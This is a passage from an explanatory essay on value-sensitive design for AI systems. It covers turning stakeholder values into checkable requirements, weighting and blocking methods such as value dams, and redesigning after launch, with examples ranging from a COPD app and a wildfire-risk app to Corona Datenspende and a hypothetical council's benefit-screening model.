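Each level exists for the sake of the one above it, so reading upwards helps the team see when a requirement no longer serves its norm. For example, the two medians might match while the system often classifies urgent requests in other languages as "routine". The association would then meet its requirement but violate its norm, so it would also need a requirement about classification errors. If people's understanding of fairness changes, the team can read downwards to find the requirements that depend on the old meaning.

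The textbook *Designing for Values* separates design principles, which a team can usually satisfy in several ways, from design requirements, which typically specify exactly how to design a feature. Exact instructions suit a button better than a trained model, because developers do not write a model's rules one by one. A requirement for a model often has to set limits on its results instead, as the one-day limit does. Ziegfeld and colleagues likewise want to define acceptable ranges for an app's behaviour. They also object that value hierarchies cannot show how values affect one another over time.

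Some values will not fit into the hierarchy. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), which discusses VSD as a way to bring public values into the design of fusion power, warns that it may be impossible to translate every value into a design feature. Tenants might want a person to listen to them when their heating fails in January. The association can meet that wish by staffing a telephone line, but this is a requirement for the organisation, and the team will miss it if they write requirements only for software.

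### Values to promote and values to respect

Umbrello and van de Poel, who built their life-cycle process for AI on VSD, distinguish values that a system should promote from values that it should respect. Designers can write a promoted value as a criterion to meet as fully as possible, but they write a respected value as a constraint that the system must satisfy, no matter how much it would gain by breaking it.

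For the housing association, speed is a value to promote and privacy is one to respect. The association might require that only the repairs team can see what tenants disclose about their health, and then choose whichever of the designs meeting that requirement gets dangerous faults fixed soonest.

If a team only adds up weighted scores, a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the association gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.4, and scores two designs out of ten. The first gets 8 for privacy and 4 for speed, for a total of 6.4. The second gets 5 for privacy and 10 for speed, for a total of 7.0, so it ranks higher. If the association had set a minimum of 7 for privacy, it would have rejected the second design before adding up the scores.

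The same value can be both respected and promoted. Safety, for example, usually has a minimum that a system must respect, but more safety beyond that minimum is still better. A team should be able to explain why it classified each value as it did, because calling a value "promoted" allows it to be traded off against others.

### Asking people what matters

Friedman and colleagues describe several ways to elicit values besides the interviews that VSD has always used. One varies a single quantity from question to question. For instance, researchers studying online public records can ask people how comfortable they would be if others could search the records by state, then by city, neighbourhood, home address and finally full name. These answers are particularly useful for specifying requirements because the point at which people become uncomfortable suggests a threshold.

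Mock-ups give people a specific design to react to. Researchers working on the security of implanted heart devices showed patients rough models of possible safeguards, including a bracelet with a password printed on it and a tattoo of the password visible only under ultraviolet light. Most people can say whether they would accept such a tattoo, though few patients would have had a view on "security versus dignity" in the abstract.

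Unlike interviews, group discussions let participants respond to one another. In the Dutch method *Begeleidingsethiek* (roughly, "guidance ethics"), a mixed group lists a technology's possible good and bad effects and uses them to identify the values involved. The group then proposes measures aimed at the technology, its surroundings or its users. Ziegfeld and colleagues considered the method for their project and found it good for a broad inventory, but not specific enough to determine how an AI system should behave.

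Starting from bad effects may be easier than starting from a stated value. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* reports an exercise in which 18 designers each chose one value from a list of ten and spent 20 minutes sketching an AI tool around it, with help from a generative AI model. Sixteen struggled to make their value concrete. One wanted a tool that boosted creativity but could not say what that meant for an interface. The designers were more reliable at noticing that something was wrong. One felt that the model's suggestions for giving users agency offered only an appearance of choice, and knew this was bad before being able to explain why.

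The researchers did not score the designers on harms and ideals separately, so the comparison rests on their reading of interviews and of what participants said while working. The exercise was also not a full VSD process, and it involved designers rather than people the tools would affect. The designers missed some harms, too. One who had chosen autonomy sketched a tool that automatically checks work against company standards, with no visible way to override it. Even so, the finding suggests an easy change to any workshop, which is to ask first what the system must never do, because the answers are often close to constraints already. Questions about what the system should do well can follow, and will probably need more help from the facilitator.

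A team should be careful about asking a chatbot for that help. Designers in the exercise chose efficiency more than any other value, and the researchers suspect that AI tools had narrowed what they imagined, since these tools readily produce ideas for efficiency. Thirteen of the 18 designers accepted suggestions too early because the suggestions sounded technically expert and seemed to match the chosen value.

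### Workshops for a lung-disease app

Ziegfeld and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, wanted a procedure for turning a group's vague concerns into limits on an AI system's behaviour. They tried it on Aerial, an app designed to detect COPD flare-ups early. Aerial combines a 12-item questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. A Bayesian network, a model that calculates probabilities from linked variables, estimates the risk of a flare-up. A separate decision model turns the estimate into advice, ranging from breathing techniques to contacting a professional immediately. Advice that is too cautious fills doctors' waiting rooms, while advice that isn't cautious enough keeps patients at home when they need treatment.

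The researchers first held a focus group with a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. Responsibility was the group's main concern, so the researchers wrote three fictional scenarios about it. They then ran a two-hour workshop to identify values with three members of their own institute, chosen because they were available. For each scenario, the participants wrote down what the app should do and why, then discussed it together.

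Much of the discussion was about smoking, including whether the app could fairly send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looked after their health and had milder symptoms. One participant thought that smokers who felt judged would hide the habit, and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another replied that an app that ignored smoking would treat symptoms but not their cause. The researchers derived ten values from the transcripts and notes: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The list is partly an interpretation, because participants seldom named a value. The facilitator rephrased their remarks as values, checking these with them where possible, and the researchers classified the rest.

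For the second workshop, the team took three of the ten values (patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare) and used published research to break them down into measurable "contributors", such as pain, stress and social support, each with a five-point scale. The participants this time were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. They chose the three contributors they thought most important and placed them along an arrow on a gameboard, leaving wider gaps where one mattered much more than the next. Then they put coloured chips on every level of each scale to show what advice would be acceptable at that level. Green meant care at home without medication, yellow meant self-treatment with medication, and red meant contacting a professional that day.

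The board produced decisions that a developer could use. When two contributors called for different advice, the group wanted the more cautious advice to prevail. They also refused to let a shortage of healthcare staff influence the app's advice. The participants corrected the researchers' preparation too, pointing out that breathlessness is a more typical symptom of COPD than pain. They wrote "shortness of breath" on a blank card and used the urgency scale to measure it.

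Together, the last decision and the rule about caution give little weight to "pressure on healthcare", one of the three values the workshop was meant to specify. A participant in the first workshop had said that patients should not go to the doctor for every cough. The second group may have been right to put the individual patient first, but nobody in the room ran a crowded practice. The decision also depended on the participants' assumption that shortages were uncommon in COPD care, and one said that the answer would be entirely different for cancer. A developer who copied the rule into another app without the assumption would misuse it.

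The study is very weak evidence of what COPD patients value, because only three people took part in each workshop and those in the first were the researchers' colleagues. It was a pilot of the method, and Ziegfeld and colleagues call for tests with more representative participants. They judged the method effective from their own observations and the participants' feedback, without comparing it with another method or building the results into the app. They do not yet know how to turn such results into a mathematical model. Effects can also reverse, as when a patient who at first enjoys managing at home later feels unsupported. In one place the paper lists lifestyle among the group's top three contributors, but in another it says the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with therapy adherence. A company with hundreds of requirements will need a more reliable way to keep track of such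 decisions.

### From survey answers to design constraints in Los Angeles

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) focused on this problem of keeping track. They studied a proposed phone app that would estimate a property's wildfire risk from photographs of its exterior, along with satellite, weather and other data. From December 2025 to March 2026, before anyone had trained a model, they surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County, where fires in January 2025 had destroyed more than 16,000 structures. Seven of the residents also took part in a 90-minute online town hall. The residents saw sketches of eight screens, which included an imaginary risk score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus ten points.

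Two-thirds of the residents said they would be likely or very likely to use the app. Many also had worries that a developer could act on. The researchers sorted the findings into nine "value dimensions" in what they call an AI Value Map. Each row runs from the evidence to one or more requirements, and then to what may happen if the developers ignore them. Three of the rows, in shortened form, look like this:

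| Value dimension | Evidence from residents | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy boundaries | 18 of 28 were concerned about privacy or data security. | Explain the use of data before upload; let residents view and delete their photographs; share nothing with third parties without separate consent. |
| Resident decision authority | 19 of 29 said cost might stop them from acting on advice, and 11 named property restrictions. | Show the cost, effort and permissions each recommendation involves; adapt advice to owners and renters. |
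| Fairness across neighbourhoods | Residents wanted the app to consider vacant lots and the upkeep of neighbouring properties. | Explain which shared conditions affect the score; test the app in varied neighbourhoods before calling it fair. |

The map lets readers challenge the researchers' reasoning. For example, one resident feared that the developers might sell personal information to insurers, while another hoped the app would help them keep their insurance. Hosseini and colleagues responded with a requirement that keeps the app separate from insurers by default but lets residents export their own records. Anyone who disagrees can see both comments and propose a different way to reconcile them. The fairness row also shows how the usual technical approach of applying one model in the same way to every house can fall short. These residents would not have been satisfied if the model ignored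 the dry brush next door.

The evidence is weak in places. None of the 30 residents lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, two of the communities the fires damaged most, and only three lived in Pasadena. More than three-quarters rated the app as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, although it did not exist when they rated it. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves and plan to refine them with residents later.

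Most of the map's requirements are still too loose to check. One is that explanations be in plain language, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a text is plain. The developers could instead require that eight out of ten test users can say, after reading the explanation, who will see their photographs. The map has no such thresholds, and it doesn't list who is responsible for each requirement or when to review it. It is intended as a starting point for use before a model exists, and it works well for that purpose.

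### Testing values in a working algorithm

Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, propose a method that continues until an algorithm is running. They criticise machine learning developers for often building algorithms without much contact with the people affected, and for relying on records of past human decisions, which do not show how people would like things to improve. Like the imaginary tax network, a model trained on the housing association's past decisions could copy its staff's prejudices and still score well on an accuracy test that used the same decisions.

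The method has five steps. Developers begin by studying the stakeholders' values, motivations and goals, and looking for conflicts among them. They use the results to choose an algorithmic approach and build prototypes. Next they work out with stakeholders how to deploy the algorithm, recruit users and collect feedback. They then deploy it and refine it based on the feedback. Finally, they evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithm, how it affects them and how accurate it is. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on Wikipedia, with an algorithm for recruiting editors to volunteer projects.

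The method helps specification mainly by bringing in stakeholders' views while developers are still choosing what the algorithm should optimise. A workshop held after that choice can improve the explanations and the buttons, but it can seldom change what counts as a good result. A team can also discover during the trial that it specified a value badly, which the Los Angeles researchers could not do with sketches. But developers also need a rule for how strong an objection must be before they change course, and the five steps do not include one.

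### Ranking values

In a value survey, people rate a fixed list of values. Surveys are quick and allow comparisons between groups, but they reveal little about people's reasons. The best-worst method, which the decision researcher Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, produces numerical weights. A participant picks the most and least important values, then states how much more important the top value is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the bottom one. With ten values this takes 17 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45. A calculation then finds the weights that fit the answers most closely. If someone considers privacy twice as important as speed and four times as important as convenience, and speed twice as important as convenience, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Real answers are rarely this consistent, and the larger the misfit,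 the less they can be trusted.

*An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* notes that the method relies on expert opinion and reports concerns that it may overlook or misrepresent individual users' preferences. Wherever the weights come from, averaging can also hide a minority for whom a feature is intolerable, and a weighted total can let a design's strengths offset a violation that should have ruled it out. Weights are therefore better suited to promoted values than to respected ones. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list both prioritising values and handling value tensions among eight "grand challenges" for VSD.

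### Value dams and flows

Value dams and flows is a method for choosing among design options that gives strong objections more weight than mild preferences. Miller and colleagues used it in a 2007 study of groupware that let employees of a large software company collaborate through a shared store of knowledge and code. The system raised conflicts among privacy, anonymity and reputation, since a contributor might want credit for a good answer but want to ask a foolish question anonymously. The team used the method to choose the system's features and the company's policies for using it.

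Friedman and colleagues explain that a team first removes every option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object. These objections are called value dams. Among the remaining options, the team gives prominence to those that a good percentage of stakeholders find appealing, which are called value flows. Researchers have used a threshold of about 7% to 10% for dams, but Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open question and give no figure for flows.

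To apply the method, the housing association could survey 40 stakeholders: 28 tenants, eight repair workers and four call handlers. Before counting the answers, it would decide that strong objections from 10% (four people) will block a feature, and that it will adopt any unblocked feature that at least half (20 people) find appealing.

| Proposed feature | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
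|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a caller's distress from tone of voice | 5 (12.5%) | 24 (60%) | Blocked |
| Show tenants why their request has its place in the queue, and let them correct errors | 1 (2.5%) | 27 (67.5%) | Adopted |
| Require a photograph of the fault | 3 (7.5%) | 22 (55%) | Adopted |
| Send weekly progress messages | 0 (0%) | 11 (27.5%) | Possible, but not a priority |

A simple majority vote would have approved the voice feature, but here five people's opposition blocks it, although 24 like it. The dam blocks only this way of recognising distress, so the association could still let callers say that they feel unsafe.

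With a threshold of 7%, three objections out of 40 would have been enough to block the photograph. The association should therefore set the threshold before it sees the results, when nobody knows which features will pass. It should also look at who objected. If the survey included only four blind tenants and three of them made the objections, the feature has failed most of a group that it will affect severely, and the overall figure of 7.5% doesn't show this. The obvious remedy is to make the photograph optional.

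Small surveys can also miss objections by chance. If exactly 10% of all the association's stakeholders strongly oppose a feature, a random sample of 40 would still contain fewer than four of them about 42% of the time, and the feature would get through. A team can use a lower threshold as a precaution, but this would block more features that hardly anyone minds. Dams can also protect the wrong people. For example, four repair workers could block a feature that let tenants report careless work. A team therefore needs to read the reasons for objections as well as count them, and it shouldn't assume that a feature is right just because stakeholders agree on it.

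### A record that allows revision

Whatever rule a team uses, its decisions will outlast people's memory of them. Staff leave, suppliers update their models, and a line in a specification begins to look either sacred or pointless. To revise a requirement sensibly, people need to know where it came from, why the team adopted it, what would count as meeting it, who is responsible for it and when somebody should reconsider it. For two of the housing association's decisions, the record might read:

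| | No analysis of callers' voices | Tenants can see and correct the reasons for their place in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Survey of 40 stakeholders; strong objections from four tenants and one call handler | Same survey; 27 found it appealing |
| Reason | Objectors feared that calm callers, and callers with an accent, would have to wait longer | Tenants said that the old system never told them why they were waiting |
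| Threshold | No audio from calls reaches the model | Eight of ten tenants in a test can state the reason for their place; staff answer corrections within two working days |
| Owner | Data protection officer | Head of repairs |
| Review date | After 12 months, or when the supplier changes the model | After six months, or when staff miss the target two months running |

Suppose the supplier then offers a version that estimates distress from written transcripts of calls. No audio reaches the model, so this version satisfies the threshold in the first column, and a manager who had only the threshold would probably approve it. A manager who also had the recorded reason would have cause for more caution, because speech recognition may make more mistakes with some accents, and a caller who speaks calmly will still seem calm in a transcript. The association therefore has grounds to test the new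 version and consult the tenants about it again. The recorded source shows which groups it should return to and which it never asked.

The owner of a requirement has to be someone who can change the system or stop its use. This is harder to arrange when several companies supply the parts, and Spiekermann and Winkler list responsibility in networks of interconnected services among the main challenges for value-based engineering. When the supplier controls the model, the head of repairs can own a requirement only if the contract lets the association demand changes or switch the model off.

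With a fixed review date, the association does not have to wait for a tenant to complain. Events such as a model update should be able to bring the date forward, as they can in both columns, because they may matter more than the passing of a year. The association should also keep old entries when it changes them. If it later relaxes the limit on unequal waiting times from one working day to three, tenants can see the earlier figure, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it.

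## Repeating the design cycle after launch

A review date on a record achieves little unless somebody carries out the review, which means going back to the people affected, reconsidering the values and changing the system. Two proposals would make this work part of value-sensitive design. Umbrello and van de Poel extend the last phase of the design process over the system's whole life. De Reuver and colleagues, who include van de Poel, add an activity in which a team questions the values it has been designing for. Both proposals assume that a team cannot foresee everything during design. The designers in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, for example, consistently struggled to anticipate how values would shift as an AI system evolved.

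### A prototype phase that does not end

Umbrello and van de Poel divide the design of an AI system into four phases, which a team repeats as often as it needs to. The first is context analysis. Whether a project starts from a technology, a value or a context of use, the team has to study the setting, because local norms affect what a value means there.

In the second phase, the team identifies values. It takes the values the system should promote from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which Umbrello and van de Poel treat as the best available approximation of what people collectively consider worthwhile. The values the system should respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from the European Union's expert group on AI. The team draws the remaining values from stakeholders and the setting.

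In the third phase, the team turns these values into requirements and can use a value hierarchy to do so. Umbrello and van de Poel take the norms in the middle of the hierarchy from Luciano Floridi and colleagues' seven principles for "AI for social good". Under one of these principles, developers should write requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release a system in small steps, taking each step only after the system has reached a minimum level of safety.

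The fourth phase is prototyping. Umbrello and van de Poel propose that trials of an AI system continue for as long as people use it, whereas a prototype ordinarily comes before the finished product. If the system stops serving the values it was designed for, or has side effects that make new values relevant, the team redesigns it and goes through the phases again. The trials should cover people's behaviour as well as technical performance. Umbrello and van de Poel compare them to trials of new drugs, which start with a few people and expand.

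Unlike a drug, which keeps the same composition from one trial to the next, a system that learns may change as it grows from a hundred users to a hundred thousand. A successful small trial is therefore weaker evidence for such a system than for a drug, and monitoring after the trial matters more.

### Corona Datenspende

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the phases of their model with Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, released on 7 April 2020. Volunteers shared their postcode and fitness tracker data, such as heart rate, sleep and activity, to help scientists estimate where COVID-19 was spreading. Umbrello and van de Poel had no part in designing the app and applied their model to it afterward.

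They describe the context as a tension between public health and economic stability. The app promotes health and has to respect values including privacy, which they consider for communities as well as individuals. Even if nobody can identify any individual volunteer, figures for a postcode could lead to discrimination against everyone who lives there. They also warn that an employer or a transport company could require people to use an officially voluntary app.

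Part of their analysis applies to a different app, because they call Datenspende a contact-tracing app and discuss users who might switch off their phones to hide whom they had met. Germany's contact-tracing app was the Corona-Warn-App, which people downloaded more than 48 million times, according to the German Federal Government's *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*. People inside the project would presumably have avoided this confusion if they had done the context analysis.

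The institute launched Datenspende without a prototype phase because of the emergency. Umbrello and van de Poel found this understandable but possibly unwise. *Blackbox-Sicherheitsbetrachtung Corona-Datenspende-App des RKI* (Tschirsich, Jäger and Zilch, 2020), an outside security analysis for the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, had already given that doubt some support. It was published twelve days after the launch, when more than 400,000 people had linked a tracker to the app.

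The institute had told volunteers that their data would be sent under a pseudonym. Tschirsich and colleagues found that, for every source except Apple Health, the institute's server fetched the data directly from the tracker company and added the pseudonym only afterwards. To fetch the data, the server stored credentials that gave access to volunteers' fitness histories and, for Fitbit, Garmin, Polar and Google Fit, their full names. Deleting the app did not automatically end this access. Outsiders could also submit invented data, which might influence local restrictions. The reviewers recommended that the app collect and pseudonymise all data on the volunteer's own phone.

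The design did not deliver the privacy that the institute had promised from the start, so nobody needed to discover a new value. A small trial might also have missed the flaw, because volunteers cannot see what passes between two servers, but it would have put far fewer people at risk while someone looked for it.

The app also changed after launch. At first, volunteers shared only tracker data and a few personal details, such as age and postcode. *Situational pathogen avoidance mediates the impact of social connectedness on preventive measures* reports that the institute added a weekly survey about users' feelings, attitudes and behaviour in October 2021. By the end of 2022, according to *Wearable data reveals distinct characteristics of individuals with persistent symptoms*, 535,556 people had contributed data, which researchers were using to study the long-term effects of infection. Volunteers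 consented to the surveys separately, but asking people about their attitudes raises different concerns from counting their steps, so on Umbrello and van de Poel's model the survey called for another pass through all four phases. Their paper appeared in February 2021, before these changes, so it illustrates only a first pass, although repetition distinguishes their model from earlier ones.

### Learning whether the goals are right

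De Reuver and colleagues' proposal, the TERC model, continues the technical, empirical and conceptual investigations throughout a platform's life. It also adds a fourth activity, reflexivity, which is a regular inquiry into whether the system still serves the right values.

They explain reflexivity with a distinction from research on organisations. In first-order learning, a team learns how to meet its given goals better, for example by finding out what users need or which configuration works best. In second-order learning, it learns whether the goals should change. A team can repeat all three traditional investigations every year and still do only first-order learning, because each round starts from the same values.

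Ride-hailing shows the difference. Uber's designers wanted to prevent discrimination, so the app hid a passenger's name until a driver had accepted the ride. Some drivers then cancelled. The researchers who measured these cancellations suggested that companies could withhold personal information altogether, though they expected some drivers to avoid certain neighbourhoods instead. Another group suggested giving less weight to ratings from users who consistently rate in a biased way. Both suggestions are examples of first-order learning because they pursue the original goal by better means.

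De Reuver and colleagues argue that Uber also needed second-order learning, which meant adding the prevention of violence against women to its values and giving up the belief that removing bias from its own software was enough. Much of the pressure to change came from outside. A law firm sued Uber in 2017 on behalf of women assaulted by drivers. In 2018 the company announced better screening of drivers, an emergency button and a way to share a trip with trusted contacts. The Chinese platform Didi suspended its car-pooling service that August, after two women were raped and killed. De Reuver and colleagues want platforms to look for such problems themselves, as a routine part of design.

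De Reuver and colleagues propose a different tool for each stage of a platform's life. During design, the team can use moral sandboxing. Software developers already look for technical faults in sandboxes, which are closed environments where experiments cannot damage the live system. In a moral sandbox, users and outside developers do as they like with the platform while the team watches for behaviour that threatens a value. The team stops when further rounds rarely reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Shortly before launch, the team runs a closed beta, in which selected users try a nearly finished version and may earn money for reporting problems. After launch, the provider uses dynamic adjustment, monitoring for conflicts between values and responding with small changes. Most providers already watch for known risks, but de Reuver and colleagues want them to notice values that nobody had listed.

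Moral sandboxing is the least convincing of the three, and its inventors admit that its use in the ride-hailing case is speculative. A driver who knows that the company is watching has a strong reason not to cancel on a Black passenger, and no trial can safely establish which drivers are violent. Sandboxing is more useful for finding out what the software permits, such as posting an advertisement that offers a spouse for sale. The rule of stopping after a round without discoveries is also doubtful, because when future uses are not yet determined, the testers may only have run out of ideas.

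Little evidence supports either life-cycle model. Both are proposals illustrated with existing products, but no team used either model to build or revise those products. In 2020, de Reuver and colleagues called for tests in robotics, machine learning and open-source software, but nobody seems to have published one.

Six years later, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, still criticise VSD for concentrating on the time before launch and for giving stakeholders no mechanism to renegotiate values afterwards. The first criticism is too sweeping because they do not discuss either life-cycle model, but the second is fair, since neither model includes a procedure for negotiation. They recommend a 1990s approach called seeding, evolutionary growth and reseeding. Designers and users create a first version together, people extend it as they use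 it, and everyone periodically stops to reorganise the system around what has accumulated. These planned reorganisations usefully supplement dynamic adjustment, because a long series of small changes can leave a system that nobody would have designed on purpose.

### Designs that leave room for change

A team must also be able to act on what it learns. Van Der Weij and colleagues, building on an earlier proposal by van de Poel, recommend three design strategies. An adaptable design lets people change the technology itself, as they do when they alter an app's settings. A design that is flexible in use can serve different purposes without being changed. For example, people who come to care more about saving energy can turn down a manual thermostat, but may be unable to overrule an automatic one. A robust design keeps working well without any change.

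A product can be technically robust or value-robust, and these goals may conflict. A technically robust product performs its function when conditions change. Designers sometimes achieve this by removing settings and alternative uses, which makes it harder to respond when values change. A value-robust product remains good enough if people come to rank or understand the relevant values differently. To find such a design, Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values that people might plausibly hold and choosing the design that scores best on average across those sets.

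A design with a high average score, however, can still do badly under one set of values. Suppose a team scores two designs out of ten under three sets. The first gets 9, 9 and 3, and the second gets 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.7, but it will serve people badly if the third set prevails. A team that wants value robustness should therefore also require a minimum score under each set.

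All three strategies have drawbacks. Every extra setting adds a configuration to test, and someone can use it to weaken a protection as easily as to strengthen one. Flexible products are easier to misuse. A value-robust design serves people's current values somewhat less well to accommodate values they may never adopt. All three strategies also take time to plan, and according to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, companies competing over generative AI leave hardly any time to think about values.

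### Meta-values

*AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) proposes separate "meta-values" for systems that change as they learn. These apply to how a system may evolve, whereas ordinary values, such as fairness, apply to what it does. Van de Poel's candidates are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. Developers should build them in as hard constraints so that learning cannot remove them.

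To make changes reversible, a system could store earlier versions of itself. Transparency would require a record of how and why the system changed, so that people can choose the right version to restore and prevent the same problem from recurring. Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list. What counts as fair depends on the setting and may change, so a permanent definition would keep the system from adapting to such changes.

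He prefers this approach to machine ethics, which tries to give AI systems their own moral reasoning so that they limit their own behavior. In 2023 he thought artificial moral intelligence was still very far off. He also argued that more complex systems built to control their surroundings tend to produce more surprises, and that objection applies however capable the machines become.

Reversibility has limits, some of which van de Poel points out. An organisation can reverse a change to a system but not its consequences, so restoring last year's model will not compensate a family that lost its home because of this year's. An old version may also depend on data that the organisation no longer collects, or on a supplier's service that no longer exists.

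Letting people intervene in a system also makes misuse possible. Van de Poel discusses a chain saw that runs only while the user holds down two controls, one with each hand. The design removes a freedom, but he thinks the added safety justifies it. For AI systems, he thinks allowing intervention may sometimes be worth the extra risk of misuse, and he wants designers to decide case by case. The risk depends largely on who can intervene. It is small when a public body can switch off its own screening tool, but may be considerable when a customer can switch off a safety filter.

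### Explaining a change and describing the setting

*Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) gives reviewers better ways to describe what has changed. It observes that VSD usually assumes a mostly stable structure in which a few parts change. Drawing on process philosophy, it treats every part of a project and its surroundings as changing, and provides a diagram for tracking the changes. Each diagram covers the period around an "event" during which a change takes place. Researchers then apply two methods from historical research, using path dependence analysis to examine how earlier choices narrowed later ones and process tracing to reconstruct the chain of causes step by step.

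This could help a review team separate causes that need different remedies. For example, it could show whether complaints rose because of a new model or a new policy introduced the same month. But someone has to notice the change before the team can look for its cause. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest ValueMonitor, a tool that could help with this. It searches texts about a technology for signs of particular values, even where the writers do not name them. It could pick up a shift in public debate about facial recognition, but probably not a grievance among a few hundred people in one city.

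For changes on that scale, a method from AI evaluation may be more useful. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends that organisations define what matters in their own setting before they choose metrics. A team collects people's concerns in their own words, turns each into a clearly defined "construct", and lists observations that would count as evidence. The result is a document called a Context Brief.

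One example is an imaginary rail company that uses AI to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. One concern is that staff may rely on the tool so heavily that they lose their own skills, which the evaluation treats as a construct called "over-reliance". The brief describes how this could happen. Recruiters are short of time and have started to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The brief also lists open questions, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether the company records those decisions. Evaluators can test some constructs on a computer, but to study over-reliance they have to watch people at work.

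Organisations can compare successive briefs to see how their concerns, definitions and criteria have changed, which would give a reflexive review specific changes to examine. The method has not yet been tried in practice. Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real deployments and warn that many organisations' documents are too incomplete or out of date to support the method.

### An example: screening benefit claims

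A hypothetical city council pays a housing benefit to 4,000 people, half of them born abroad. Every quarter, a model selects some recipients for an extra check, and they must resubmit their bank statements and rental contract. The council has specified fairness as a limit on flag rates, meaning the share of each group that the model selects. The higher rate may be at most 1.25 times the lower.

In the first quarter, the model flags 6% of the claimants born abroad and 5% of the others. The ratio is 1.2, so the model passes. A year later the rates are 9% and 6%, and the ratio of 1.5 triggers a repair. The council restores the earlier version while its analysts investigate. They find that the model has been more likely to flag claimants who change address often since it was last retrained, and that people born abroad are more likely to live in short-term lets. The analysts remove the variable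 and the ratio falls below the limit. This is first-order learning, because the council has corrected the model without reconsidering what fairness requires.

With groups this small, the ratio also moves by chance. If the model's underlying rates stayed at 6% and 5%, the measured ratio would still exceed 1.25 in more than a third of quarters, but it would reach 1.5 in only about one in twenty. A sensible council would investigate any breach but rule out chance before rebuilding the model. Combining several quarters would reduce false alarms, but real problems would take longer to find.

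Then claimants begin to complain about repeated checks. One woman has submitted the same papers four times in a year and passed every time. The model meets all its requirements, and nobody could have detected the problem from the flag rates. At a rate of 5%, the model flags 100 of the 2,000 native-born claimants each quarter. Over a year, it could flag 400 different people once each or the same 100 people four times, and the rate would be 5% either way.

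The council asks the claimants what bothers them instead of treating this as a matter of service and shortening the forms. It learns that most accept being checked but resent remaining under suspicion after they have passed. None of the council's values covered this, so it adds one called "trust after clearance". Under the new requirement, nobody who has passed a check is selected again within 12 months unless their circumstances change, apart from a small random sample used to measure how much fraud the rule lets through. The council has now changed its goals as well as its model, which is second-order learning. It has also accepted that somebody who passes in January is unlikely to face another check if they start cheating in February.

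The example suggests that a team needs several kinds of trigger, whether or not the law requires it to monitor the system:

| Trigger for a review | What it can bring to light | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of flag rates above 1.25 | Unequal selection of the two groups | Harm that affects both groups equally, or the same people repeatedly |
| Ten complaints about one subject in a quarter | Values that nobody has listed | Harm to people who are afraid or unable to complain |
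| New model version, data source or use | Problems that a change is about to cause | Shifts in what people expect |
| A fixed date each year | Slow changes that set off no other trigger | Anything urgent |

### Where the cycle breaks

The council learned about the repeated checks only because somebody counted the complaints by subject. If call handlers had dealt with each complaint separately and closed the file, there would have been no trigger, and every quarterly report would have shown a fair model. People who depend on the council for their rent may also hesitate to complain about it. Volunteers gave the first public warning about Datenspende. Tschirsich and colleagues noted that even experts could not verify what the institute said about its own security.

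A warning is also useless if nobody has the duty and the power to act on it. De Reuver and colleagues assign the task to the provider. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, object that this helps little in practice when the provider does nothing. They discuss software that predicts which patients will misuse opioids, partly from facts such as a criminal record or a past sexual assault. The software grew out of older record-keeping systems, so a team never had a clear starting point at which to build values in. A doctor may believe the software's score over the patient, who has no influence on the software.

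Pozzi and Tacq want VSD to serve people in that position too, such as patient activists. Their model is Turkopticon, a tool that added workers' reviews to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The reviews put workers in touch with one another and helped them decide which tasks to accept. This improved the workers' situation without any decision by the site's owner, but the improvement is limited, since they still have no right to a minimum wage.

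Lock-in can stop a provider that wants to change its system. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it can arise in a single office as well as on a global platform. Suppose the council's debt collectors start using the model's flags to decide whom to visit, and the housing department uses them to rank applications. Any change to the model now disrupts two other services, whose managers will argue against it. The council can guard against this by holding a review whenever the model is put to a new use, and by making sure its staff can still select claims without the model.

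Finally, the reviewers may be too close to the project to see what is wrong. De Reuver and colleagues warn that a team which has worked on a platform from the beginning may find it hard to examine the unintended effects of a small change in how people behave. They recommend involving trained ethicists throughout the platform's life. But an ethicist who has spent five years on the same team and is paid by the provider may have become as close to the project as anyone else. Tschirsich and colleagues had the opposite problem. They were independent enough to contradict the institute in public, but they could examine only what was visible from outside and called their own analysis selective. A council that wanted reviewers with both independence and inside knowledge could give outside reviewers access to its records and let them publish what they find.

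## Keeping affected people involved while a system is in use

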